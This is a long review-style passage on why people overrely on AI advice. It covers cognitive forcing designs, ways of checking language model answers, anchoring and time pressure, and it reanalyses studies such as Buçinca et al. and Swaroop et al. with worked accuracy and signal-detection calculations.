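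Buçinca and colleagues explain overreliance differently. They think people follow rules of thumb based on a general impression of the AI instead of weighing each recommendation. On this view, an explanation can increase acceptance just by being there, because it makes the AI look competent.

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) describes an experiment in which people made better nutritional decisions when they saw an AI's recommendation and explanation before choosing, but did not learn anything about nutrition. This suggests that they did not work through the explanations, since doing so would probably have taught them something.

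Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found direct signs that people skim an AI's advice. The 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, then saw an AI's suggestion and could change their answer. The researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong option inside one explanation, and 87% of the participants shown that explanation missed the instruction. In 45% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice.

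But people skimmed selectively. They spent about half as long on the advice when the AI agreed with their first answer, and the hidden instruction happened to be in a case where the AI always agreed. A cost-benefit account can explain this, because reading an explanation is of little use to someone who already has the same answer, but so can a simple rule like "if it agrees with me, move on".

People mostly describe their own habits as rules. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) asked players how they had used an AI assistant in Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers look for stalled blood vessels in videos. Players most often said they followed the assistant when they were unsure. Ten said they used it to verify their decision or took a second look when it disagreed with them, and six ignored it. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants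 said they always verify what a language model tells them, 51% said they do so selectively, and 11% said they never do. One participant checked answers that seemed strange, following "my gut instinct". Another was more likely to check when a mistake would matter more, which is close to the formula above. These are self-reports, and the 38% is hard to believe given how people behave in experiments.

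The two accounts overlap. In both, thinking takes effort and people ration it. Deciding whether to check also takes effort, so someone with hundreds of decisions to make may do best by adopting a rule and sticking to it. Both accounts also predict that cognitive forcing functions will reduce overreliance, which Vasconcelos and colleagues explain by saying that these functions make simply accepting the AI's answer take more effort. The same behaviour often fits either account. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), which gave people evidence for and against, only 62.6% looked at both sides in every round. The paper describes this as superficial engagement, but also suggests that people may have decided the evidence wasn't worth their time.

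To separate the accounts, an experiment would have to vary the effort of checking unpredictably from one question to the next, with the same person and the same AI, and record whether people check. People who weigh that effort each time should check more when checking is easy, while people who follow a general impression of the AI should check about equally often on every question. The maze studies come close to this test. The same people overrelied more on medium mazes than on easy ones, which an overall impression of the AI cannot explain. But they could have been following a slightly better rule, solving the small mazes themselves and trusting the AI on the big ones. The researchers also removed most of what might shape an impression of the AI, such as a name or an accuracy figure, because small changes of this kind had affected results in pilot tests. That sensitivity is a point in favour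 of Buçinca and colleagues' account.

Another approach is to ask what an explanation changes. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell right advice from wrong advice from their general willingness to accept it. Call the share of right advice that people accept *H*, and the share of wrong advice that they accept *F*. Then

discrimination = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

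bias = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Discrimination of zero means that people accept right and wrong advice equally often, and a negative bias means that they tend to accept. A cheaper check should improve discrimination. An explanation that only makes the AI look competent should shift the bias. When the AI disagreed with them, Spillner and colleagues' participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong, which gives a discrimination of only 0.36. Among people with no experience of AI who read text explanations, the figures were 77% and 73%, or about 0.1. Those explanations were persuasive, but almost useless for telling good advice from bad.

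I think the most likely answer is a mixture, in which people mostly follow rules, and the rules respond to costs.

### Checking what language models write

Language models produce plausible text faster than anyone can check it, so the time and effort of checking become a practical problem. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of checking. Their 162 participants judged facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had a language model's explanation of the answer.

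| What participants could consult | Time per answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 84% | 19% |
| Language model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 98% | 60% |

(The times cover only answers that people judged correctly. The last two columns are approximate and follow from the reported averages for accuracy and acceptance.)

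The paragraphs cut the time by more than a quarter without making people accept more errors, though people rejected more right answers. The explanation was the quickest to use, and people who had it accepted most of the errors. This was not visible in overall accuracy, which differed by only five points between the groups, not a significant difference. A rough calculation gives similar discrimination in all three groups, between 1.8 and 2.0, but a bias of −1.2 with the explanation compared with −0.4 with the full article. So the explanation seems to have made people more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, as Buçinca and colleagues would expect.

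This complicates the lesson from the mazes. Reading the explanation took little effort, but it was not really a check. Unlike a paragraph from the article, which contains the evidence, an explanation gives another model's opinion of the evidence, which the reader would also need to verify. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, however. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but had actually asked the model to justify it. Trusting an independent checker would have been fairly reasonable.

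*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar contrast between evidence and argument among 308 people answering difficult factual questions. Sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept right ones, although explanations increased acceptance of right answers more. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes scoring models on whether their justifications help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and concludes that improving the score requires outside information suited to the subject.

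Speed alone is a poor guide to whether a checking aid works. In *HoT* (2025), people verified language models' answers in nearly 25% less time when the models highlighted the facts they had used from the question. But people can also save time by missing errors, as Irons and colleagues' results show.

A tool meant to help people check an AI's answer can fail because it takes too much effort to use. *PaperTrail* (2026) presents a tool that breaks a language model's answer into claims and matches each one to evidence in the source papers. The 26 researchers who tried it trusted the model's answers less than when they had ordinary citations, but they edited its text about as much. They liked the idea of checking each claim, but time pressure, a slow system and a complicated interface made this difficult.

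Warnings about uncertainty might help people decide what to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) recorded whether people clicked on links or searched the web before settling on an answer. Marking uncertainty for the whole answer, or word by word, did not significantly reduce checking. With whole-answer marking, people checked less when the model was right than when it was wrong, which is when they should save effort.

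### Judgements without a quick check

Mazes make an AI's answer unusually easy to check. Anyone can check a path by eye, and in these experiments a wrong answer always came with a visible error. Real AI systems often give a wrong answer with a convincing explanation. The mazes were also low-stakes, and some participants enjoyed them.

Many professional judgements can't be checked against a known answer. Nobody can look up whether a defendant will reoffend or a student will drop out, because the outcome depends partly on things that haven't happened yet. Doctors face a similar problem when they choose a treatment. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), clinicians chose the same treatment as an AI about 42% of the time, compared with 33% when they had not seen its recommendation. Those who engaged with the advice tended to criticise it while keeping their own assessment. One said it had prompted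 more thought about starting vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but clinicians in that position had mostly settled on a plan already. They could compare the AI's opinion with their own, but had no quick way to find out which was right.

In such cases, a rule based on the AI's overall reliability may be the best a person can do. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time working with an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, accepting the AI's answer is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong, though most studies would count that as overreliance. Fok and Weld would rather judge reliance by whether the person should have expected the AI to do better than they would. To form that expectation, people need to know the AI's track record on similar cases. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians wanted similar information.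 They had no time to read explanations for individual patients and asked for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated.

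## Designs that make people think before they accept advice

Designers who can't make an AI's answer easier to check can still add a step that makes people think before accepting it. Buçinca and colleagues tested such steps, called cognitive forcing functions, an idea borrowed from medicine. They kept the AI's explanation the same and changed what people had to do before seeing it. But the added step applies to every decision, including those where the AI is right.

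### Three ways to hold back advice

All three of their designs hid the AI's suggestion and explanation at first:

- **Advice on request** appeared only when people clicked a button. Buçinca and colleagues thought of this as a mild form of forcing, and expected people to engage with an explanation they had asked for.
- **Own answer first** meant choosing an ingredient and its replacement alone, then seeing the AI's suggestion and having a chance to change the answer. They expected people to be curious about why the AI had disagreed with them.
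- **A 30-second wait** came with the message "AI is processing the image". People could use the time to form a guess, then check whether the explanation supported it.

The study compared these designs with two screens that showed the AI's advice first. Both listed the ingredients the AI had recognised in the photograph and four replacements for the one it estimated had the most carbohydrate. They also showed how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. One screen also showed the AI's confidence when that confidence was low. Results for the two screens did not differ significantly, so the figures below combine them as "plain explanations".

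The simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient only when it failed to recognise the one with the most carbohydrate. For example, potatoes might be visible in the photograph but missing from the AI's list. People could catch the error by comparing the list with the photograph, which takes less effort than checking most AI advice, so the forcing designs mainly had to get them to look.

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and analysed the answers of 199. Most of those excluded had repeatedly chosen ingredients that weren't on the plate. Each participant did 13 meals with one design and 13 with another, with the first meal in each set for practice. The AI was wrong on three of the other 12 in each set. People chose from about ten ingredients, so a random guess would be right about 10% of the time. They earned $2.50 for around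 15 minutes' work, with a $3 bonus for the best performer in each batch, so not much depended on their answers.

### Gains on bad advice and losses on good advice

The table shows how often people found the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. The figures for people without AI are for the same meals.

| | Without AI | Plain explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: found the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
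| AI wrong: chose the AI's ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: chose another wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |
| All meals: found the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI right: found the right ingredient (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

With plain explanations, people faced with a wrong suggestion did no better than if they had guessed. Forcing more than tripled their accuracy, and nearly all of the fall in overreliance went to right answers, since the share of other wrong answers hardly changed. But people in the forcing designs still did much worse on these meals than people who had no AI at all. (The 48% probably overstates how many of them were following the AI. People working alone got about half of these meals wrong too, and some of them presumably chose the same ingredient as the AI.)

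Buçinca and colleagues had also predicted that forcing would improve accuracy over all meals. It didn't, as the difference between 56% and 57% was not significant. They did not report accuracy separately for the meals where the AI was right, but the other averages imply it:

accuracy when the AI is right = (overall accuracy − 0.25 × accuracy when the AI is wrong) ÷ 0.75

plain explanations: (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) ÷ 0.75 = 0.72

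forcing designs: (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) ÷ 0.75 = 0.67

Over 100 meals, forcing would therefore add nearly five right answers on the 25 where the AI was wrong and lose nearly four on the 75 where it was right. At these rates, forcing would lower overall accuracy if the AI were right more than about 79% of the time.

The five-point loss is an estimate from rounded averages. Each overall average has a standard error of about two points, so the true loss could be close to zero or twice as large. But two findings suggest it is real. Vasconcelos and colleagues write that forcing also reduced reliance on correct advice in this experiment, and the same calculation for the complete swap (the right ingredient and the best replacement) gives a similar loss, from about 46% to 41%. Forcing raised accuracy on the complete swap from 3% to 9% when the AI was wrong, but overall accuracy was 33% with forcing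 and 35% without it, again not a significant difference.

People in the forcing designs seem to have had some success in choosing which advice to reject, though not enough to clearly improve their overall accuracy. Their accuracy moved nearly half of the way towards the unaided figure on meals where the AI was wrong (19 of 41 points), but only about a sixth of the way on meals where it was right (5 of 32). If forcing had just made people rely more on their own judgement, whatever the AI suggested, the two proportions should have been the same. If people had ignored the AI at random, often enough to produce the same gain on bad advice, overall accuracy would have dropped to about 50%.

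The AI alone would have scored 75%, far more than either group. The whole shortfall comes from meals where the AI was right and people chose something else, which happened on an estimated 28% of those meals with plain explanations and 33% with forcing. Buçinca and colleagues partly blame overreliance, but accepting a wrong suggestion can't make a person score lower than the AI, because the AI gets that meal wrong too. Some of the people who chose something else may have been careless rather than sceptical. With advice on request, some may never have clicked the button to see the AI's answer.

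What a designer should try to fix depends on the goal. Plain explanations already helped people do better than they would alone, raising accuracy from 42% to 56%. To do better than the AI, people need to accept more of its good advice, and forcing seems to have made them accept less. Forcing is most useful when the designer cares mainly about robustness, for instance because the AI's errors do much more harm than other errors. On the meals the AI got wrong, people's swaps reduced carbohydrate by 24% on average without AI, 3% with plain explanations and 11% with forcing.

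### Is it the pause or the explanation?

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another on any measure. The study could have missed a real difference, because the number of answers suggests only about 44 people used each design, and each of them saw three wrong suggestions. It is also possible that any interruption would have had the same effect.

In *when are cognitive forcing functions interesting*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2022) admits some disappointment at results like these: "all you have to do is interrupt people to improve their decisions?" But she thinks an interruption is a good baseline because it shows how much people would improve just by paying attention. A cleverer explanation or a new way of displaying uncertainty should have to beat that baseline. Otherwise, people may have improved only because the display was new and made them stop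 for a moment.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) points out that even forcing designs explain only the machine's recommendation. Someone who waits 30 seconds and decides that the potatoes have the most carbohydrate may then get four replacements for the peas, with figures for each, and nothing about potatoes. The AI gives them no help in comparing their own idea with its suggestion. This may be part of the reason why accuracy stayed at 27% when the advice was bad, compared with 49% for people working alone.

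### Effort, liking and trust

A common summary of the meal experiment is that forcing reduced overreliance but made the task feel harder. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, write that it came "at the cost of increased perceived difficulty and frustration". They also describe the participants as having to consider why the AI might be wrong, which none of the three designs asked them to do. The average ratings, on a scale from one to five, show something different:

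| Statement | Without AI | Plain explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I found this task difficult" | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| "The system was complex" | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| "I trust this AI's suggestions for optimal replacement" | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |

People found the system more complex with forcing than with plain explanations, but they found the task no harder. Complexity was the only one of the four ratings on which the two groups differed significantly. None of the statements people rated was about frustration. The extra step plausibly made the interface more awkward without making the choice itself feel harder.

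However, people gave a single rating after each set of 13 meals, and the averages are imprecise enough that the study could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a point. Buçinca and colleagues also did not report how much time forcing took, although answering first adds a step to every decision and thirteen 30-second waits add up to six and a half minutes.

The idea that people dislike effective designs comes from correlations. Participants who liked and trusted the system less did better on the meals where the AI was wrong, and those who found the task harder were more likely to spot the right ingredient in those meals. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between how acceptable a design is and how well it protects people from the AI's errors.

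That may be true, but the correlations don't show that better protection made people like the design less. People filled in the questionnaire after doing the meals, and someone who has just caught an AI making three mistakes in 12 has good reason to trust it less. Someone who accepted everything may have found the work easy and the AI impressive. Differences between people could therefore produce the same correlations even if everyone had used the same screen. The comparison between designs is better evidence. Liking and trust were slightly lower with forcing, but neither difference was significant.

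### Who benefits?

Buçinca and colleagues worried that forcing would mostly help people who already enjoy thinking. They measured Need for Cognition with four questions and split the participants at the median. The percentages in this table come from their results, apart from the estimates for correct advice, which use the same calculation as before:

| | Higher half, plain explanations | Higher half, forcing | Lower half, plain explanations | Lower half, forcing |
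|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: found the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| AI wrong: chose the AI's ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| AI wrong: complete swap right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| AI right: found the right ingredient (estimate) | 85% | 81% | 57% | 50% |
| All meals: found the right ingredient | 66% | 68% | 45% | 44% |

They conclude that forcing benefited the higher half more, but the evidence for this is suggestive at best. It comes mainly from the complete swap, where the gain on bad advice was significant for the higher half but not for the lower half. That doesn't establish that the two halves differ. The gains were nine points for the higher half and three for the lower, and a rough calculation from the standard errors puts the six-point difference anywhere from about −2 to 14. For finding the right ingredient, both halves improved significantly and by similar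 amounts.

The baseline differences are larger. With plain explanations, people in the higher half accepted wrong suggestions more often than people in the lower half, which is surprising for people who enjoy thinking. They also seem to have accepted far more of the right ones. People in the lower half chose the AI's ingredient about half the time whether it was right or wrong, and they often chose a wrong ingredient that the AI had not suggested. They may have been guessing or paying little attention to the AI, so calling them less prone to overreliance would be technically correct but misleading.

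The people who enjoy thinking were also the ones who minded the forcing designs. In the half with higher Need for Cognition, trust fell significantly from 3.89 to 3.56 and liking from 3.75 to 3.44, while the lower half's ratings did not change significantly. Perhaps people who already think about a problem see less need for a screen that makes them do it. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people lower in Need for Cognition might accept stricter steps and gain more from them, but they did not test this.

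### Steps that people can click through

People can also complete an added step without thinking harder. This may have happened in a randomised trial, without AI, reported in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019). Doctors and medical students worked through ten short cases, each written to trigger a particular bias, such as settling on the first diagnosis that fits. After each case, half also had to complete an on-screen checklist called SLOW, answering whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be.

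The group with the SLOW checklist got an average of 2.8 cases right and took about 24 and a half minutes in total. The group without it got an average of 3.1 right and took about 22 and a half minutes. Neither difference was significant. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether people clicked through the checklist just to reach the next case, which would explain why it did not clearly slow them down.

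The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. About three-quarters of the people who started gave incomplete or unusable answers, leaving 37 in each group, compared with a planned total of about 168. But in separate interviews, doctors who used the checklist liked it and felt it made them more thoughtful. Some reconsidered how they had first framed a case, and their treatment plans became safer even when the diagnosis didn't improve, a benefit that a count of correct answers would miss.

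Other medical results are mixed too. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes one trial in which mental health professionals trained to recognise such biases diagnosed bipolar disorder in children more accurately, and another in which training in forcing strategies did not reduce medical students' errors. Most of this evidence concerns training rather than a step on the screen, so it is weak evidence about AI interfaces. But it suggests that the success of forcing in medicine, which inspired the meal experiment, was less well established than the label "cognitive forcing" implies.

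### Leaving part of the explanation out

Another way to make people think is to show them only part of the AI's reasoning. As Ghosh and colleagues explain, people then have to interpret or reconstruct what is missing. They get some help from the start, without a delay.

De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) applied this idea in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. Ghosh and colleagues write that overreliance has been reduced by two kinds of explanation: partial ones, and ones that contrast the AI's choice with a plausible alternative. In some cases, these explanations also helped people learn over the longer term without making them less accurate on the task at hand. But if a full explanation already makes an answer easy to check, removing part of it could make the answer harder to check without making anyone check more carefully.

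### Questions about an AI's plan

Many AI tools now show a plan of the steps they propose to take, along with the work they produce. Reviewing a plan is harder than choosing an ingredient, because a step can look sensible and still be wrong for the job. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether questions about the plan would help people notice such steps.

Their 214 participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing jobs, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans had a planted flaw, which carried over into the draft: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. After reading the plan and draft and rating how ready they were to use, participants did one of four things:

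- Some chose a step in the plan and identified what the AI had assumed when it included that step.
- Some picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- Some answered both questions, starting with the one about assumptions.
- The rest just clicked a button to proceed.

Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback for the AI, which the researchers used to measure overreliance and underreliance.

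People who answered the assumptions question overrelied least, and people who answered the what-if question overrelied most. This was the only significant difference in overreliance between any two groups, so neither question did significantly better or worse than the button. The paper's main finding is that asking about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". The results support this only in comparison with the what-if question, and are not good evidence that asking a question is better than asking nothing.

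Underreliance did not differ significantly between the groups. It was lowest with the assumptions question and highest with the button, so there was no sign that the question made people do worse with good advice, as seems to have happened in the meal experiment. But only two of the five jobs had sound plans, and one of those was a warm-up with a 22-word source text, so there was little chance to see such an effect.

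A second analysis in the paper, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, reverses two of the unadjusted results. It gives the assumptions group the lowest accuracy (33%, compared with 52% for people who only clicked the button), although that group had the highest unadjusted accuracy. It also makes flawed plans look easier to judge than sound ones, while the unadjusted results show the opposite. The most likely explanation is that the researchers accidentally coded right answers as wrong and vice versa. If so, the analysis would support the assumptions question over the button. But the paper gives two very different significance levels for that comparison (*p* = 0.002 and, after adjustment for multiple comparisons, *p* = 0.33), so the analysis can't establish which works better.

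The questions did not measurably increase overall workload. Ghosh and colleagues measured workload on five of the six NASA-TLX scales, leaving out physical demand, and found no significant difference in average scores between the four groups. When asked how mentally demanding the questions themselves were, people rated the assumptions question as less demanding than the two questions together. Reading hundreds of words of source text and draft probably took so much effort that one more question made little difference.

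People's opinions of the questions were a poor guide to how well the questions worked. Participants rated the pair of questions as significantly more helpful than either question alone. Yet people who answered both overrelied somewhat more than people who answered only the assumptions question, although this difference was not significant. The paper's abstract reports that people found the what-if question more helpful than the assumptions question, but the difference in ratings was not significant. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried each question on its own, six preferred the assumptions question and four preferred the what-if question.

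The interviews suggest why the assumptions question might work better. One participant had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start checking it. The question led them back to a particular step, where they noticed that the AI seemed to assume access to information that wasn't in the source. They could confirm this by looking at the source. To answer the what-if question, people have to imagine a different plan and work out its consequences, which may not reveal anything wrong with the actual plan. One person described this as "more mental work than I expected".

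The two questions also differed in how much help they gave. The assumptions question came with multiple-choice answers written by GPT-4o, including one meant to state the real assumption behind the step, while the what-if question used a fixed template. So some of the benefit may have come from the extra information rather than the kind of thinking the question encouraged. A fairer test would give both groups the same information about the plan and include a third group who had to pause for just as long without answering anything.

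## The order and timing of advice, and work under time pressure

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice changes both whether they look at the evidence or the advice first and how long the decision takes. The meal experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes. Other researchers have varied the order of advice, the time people have to decide and the AI's response time, and some also measured how fast people worked.

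### Anchoring on the AI's answer

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1974 that people start from this answer, the anchor, and adjust away from it. Adjusting takes effort, so people tend to stop once they reach an answer that seems plausible. Later researchers argued that stopping early can be a reasonable way to trade accuracy for time. If so, people with more time should move further from a wrong anchor.

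Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, describe anchoring as giving the AI's answer too much weight. A simplified version of their model is

final odds = prior odds × (evidence ratio) × (advice ratio)^β

where β = 1 gives the advice its proper weight and a larger β means anchoring. Suppose someone has to predict whether a student will pass a class, starting from even odds. The student's record is three times as likely for someone who fails as for someone who passes, so the evidence ratio is 1/3. An AI that is right 70% of the time predicts a pass, so the advice ratio is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. With β = 1, the odds of a pass are about 0.8 to 1, and the person should predict a fail. With β = 2, they are about 1.8 to 1, and the person follows the AI.

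The model treats the student's record and the AI's prediction as independent evidence. But the AI usually bases its prediction on the same record, so someone who has read the record carefully should give the AI even less weight than the model does.

People who answer before seeing the AI's prediction have to weigh the record on their own, so the prediction can't influence which facts they notice. Comparing their answer with the AI's then takes more thought and time, even when the two agree. They can also anchor on their first answer, because people who have worked hard on an answer may pay less attention to good advice.

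### Does more time weaken the anchor?

Rastogi and colleagues gave 47 people ten facts about each of 36 students, such as past failures and absences, along with an AI's prediction of whether the student would pass. To encourage anchoring, they told participants that the AI was 85% accurate. Only 58% of the predictions were right, partly because the researchers had flipped eight correct ones in cases of medium difficulty, where participants had a fair chance of noticing the error. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and could not move on early.

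On the flipped predictions, people disagreed with the AI 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. Disagreement rose by about one percentage point per second, but this estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.1 to 1.8. On the other 28 predictions, people disagreed about 10% of the time however long they had, so extra time did not make them reject advice indiscriminately. But a quarter of those 28 were wrong, so people caught at most about two in five of the errors the AI made on its own.

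A second experiment, with 479 people, used only the AI's natural errors. The AI had seven of the ten facts, so participants knew things that it didn't. Some people had 18 seconds for every student. Others had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high, and some of these people also saw whether its confidence was low or high. The table shows accuracy on the cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence:

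| Group | Time on these cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| AI, same time for every student | 18 seconds | 36.4% |
| AI, more time when its confidence was low | 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 25 seconds | 43.8% |

The extra seven seconds made almost no difference on their own. People did better when they also learned that the AI was unsure, but everyone who saw the AI's confidence also had the timing changed, so the confidence information alone may have produced the whole gain. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group, including the one without AI.

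Varying the time without explaining why may have backfired. When the AI was confident, people who had 10 seconds and no explanation agreed with it 84% of the time, compared with 88% for those who always had 18 seconds. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that longer pauses on the doubtful cases made the AI seem worse than it was.

### Prescribing medicine to aliens

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) compared advice-first and answer-first designs on both accuracy and speed. Participants chose medicines for sick aliens, each with a list of symptoms and its own set of rules. Under one rule, for example, migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure together might call for tranquillisers, and under another, brain fog might cause low blood pressure. Participants had to work through the rules in the right order.

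Each alien had two medicines that worked. People scored 1 point for choosing the one that treated more of the symptoms, half a point for the other, and 0 for a wrong medicine. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, so it would have averaged 0.70 points on its own. It also named the intermediate symptom behind its choice, such as low blood pressure, which people could check against the rules. Swaroop and colleagues counted an answer as overreliance when it matched the AI's and was wrong or only second-best.

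In the first experiment, 159 participants worked four five-minute shifts, alternating between shifts with and without timers. One timer counted down the shift. Another suggested 60 seconds per alien and turned red when the time ran out, but there was no penalty for going over. Points per minute in the table are the average score divided by the average number of seconds, multiplied by 60.

| First experiment | Average score | Seconds per alien | Overreliance | Points per minute |
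|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice-first, no timers | 0.74 | 48 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Answer-first, no timers | 0.75 | 65 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Advice-first, timers | 0.72 | 39 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Answer-first, timers | 0.75 | 56 | 0.42 | 0.80 |

Without timers, an hour of advice-first work would cover 75 aliens and earn about 56 points, compared with 55 aliens and about 42 points for answer-first work. Advice-first is clearly better if there is always another patient waiting.

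With only 20 alien patients and plenty of time, people would score slightly higher with answer-first, earning 15 points in about 22 minutes, compared with 14.8 points in 16 minutes with advice-first. That 0.2-point difference could easily be chance. The better argument for answer-first is that people accept bad advice less often. At these rates, they would follow a wrong or second-best recommendation for about 15 of every 100 patients, compared with 20 with advice-first.

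How much that matters depends on the harm done. Suppose each bad recommendation someone follows deducts extra points, on top of the lower score for that alien. Answer-first would then match advice-first in points per minute only if the deduction were about two points, the value of two perfect prescriptions. A hospital might well consider a dangerous prescription worse than that, but a company sorting customer emails probably wouldn't think so of a misfiled email. Even this rough calculation may favour answer-first too much, because the experiment found a statistically reliable difference between the two designs in speed but not in overreliance.

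### What happened without earlier time pressure

In the first experiment, people who had worked a shift with timers kept working quickly when the timers disappeared, so the results without timers come partly from people who had already learned to rush. For the second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues recruited 316 people and gave each a single 20-minute shift, either with or without timers.

| Second experiment | Average score | Seconds per alien | Overreliance | Points per minute |
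|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice-first, no timers | 0.77 | 76 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Answer-first, no timers | 0.79 | 79 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Advice-first, timers | 0.74 | 41 | 0.59 | 1.08 |
| Answer-first, timers | 0.76 | 55 | 0.44 | 0.83 |

Without timers, the two designs did not differ reliably in speed, score or overreliance, and advice-first lost its large advantage in points per minute. With timers, people who saw the advice first were reliably faster and overrelied on it reliably more, while scores remained similar. The trade-off between speed and overreliance therefore seems to depend on time pressure. When people had time, those who saw the advice first apparently still worked through the rules.

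Time pressure lowered scores much more among people working without AI. Their average score fell from 0.66 to 0.51, though there was no such drop in the first experiment. When people are rushed, advice that is usually right is valuable even if they follow it too readily.

Answering first may also have a larger effect than the puzzles showed. The rules were unfamiliar to everyone, so many participants were probably already thinking hard, whichever design they used. An added step has more room to change how people think in familiar work, where they can respond out of habit.

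### Occasional advice and the scarcity effect

Some participants had a mixed version, in which each alien puzzle was randomly set to be no-AI, advice-first or answer-first. In the second experiment without timers, they took 60 seconds on advice-first puzzles and 95 on answer-first ones. This gap was much bigger than the one between the separate groups, and individual differences in speed can't explain it because the same people did both kinds of puzzle.

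One likely reason is that they relied on the advice more when they didn't always get it. On advice-first puzzles, they overrelied on it significantly more than people who had advice on every puzzle. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, had already named this the scarcity effect, in which people tended to respond more strongly to advice the less often they received it. If designers show advice only when it is most useful, people may therefore scrutinise it less.

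Scarcity had no reliable effect when people worked with timers. Swaroop and colleagues think time pressure had already raised overreliance so much that scarcity added nothing. They also found no scarcity effect on answer-first puzzles, although Noti and Chen had found one when people answered first. This may be because people were more invested in their own answers to the puzzles, which took nearly a minute each, than in their answers to Noti and Chen's questions, which took about ten seconds.

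The mixed version's results differed between experiments. In the first, it had the highest overreliance, and its score with timers was 0.65, reliably below the scores of both other AI designs. In the second, its score with timers was 0.73, close to the others, and its overreliance was no higher than with the answer-first design.

### People who overrely and people who don't

Swaroop and colleagues also divided participants into two equal groups by how often they followed bad advice. In both experiments, people who overrelied on the AI in the first half tended to do so in the second half too. The exception was people who began the first experiment without timers. Their early behaviour did not predict their later behaviour, which suggests that a change in working conditions can disrupt the pattern.

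Only the half who overrelied less did better than both the AI alone and people without AI. This is partly true by definition, since people who reject bad advice will usually score higher. But the pattern mostly held when the researchers sorted people by the first half of the session and measured their scores in the second. Personality questionnaires, including Need for Cognition, did not significantly predict who would overrely.

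Among people in the mixed version who had timers, those who overrelied on the AI scored about 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70% when they answered first. Those who overrelied less did about equally well either way and were faster when the advice came first. Swaroop and colleagues looked for these differences after the experiment, in small groups, so the differences need to be tested in a new experiment.

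### Deadlines, penalties and rushing

A small study of pathologists' work also suggests that people rely on AI more when they are rushed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far 28 participants moved from their own estimate towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely). The average rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it, a modest increase. Whether this shift helps or harms depends on how good the advice is.

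The effect of time pressure also depends on which part of the decision people have to rush. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao, Gomez and Huang in which people gave an answer before seeing the AI's advice and could then reconsider it. Less time for the first answer did not consistently increase reliance on the AI, but less time to reconsider usually reduced it, presumably because people who had no time to take in the advice kept their first answer. A tight limit on reconsidering could therefore remove much of the benefit of having an AI.

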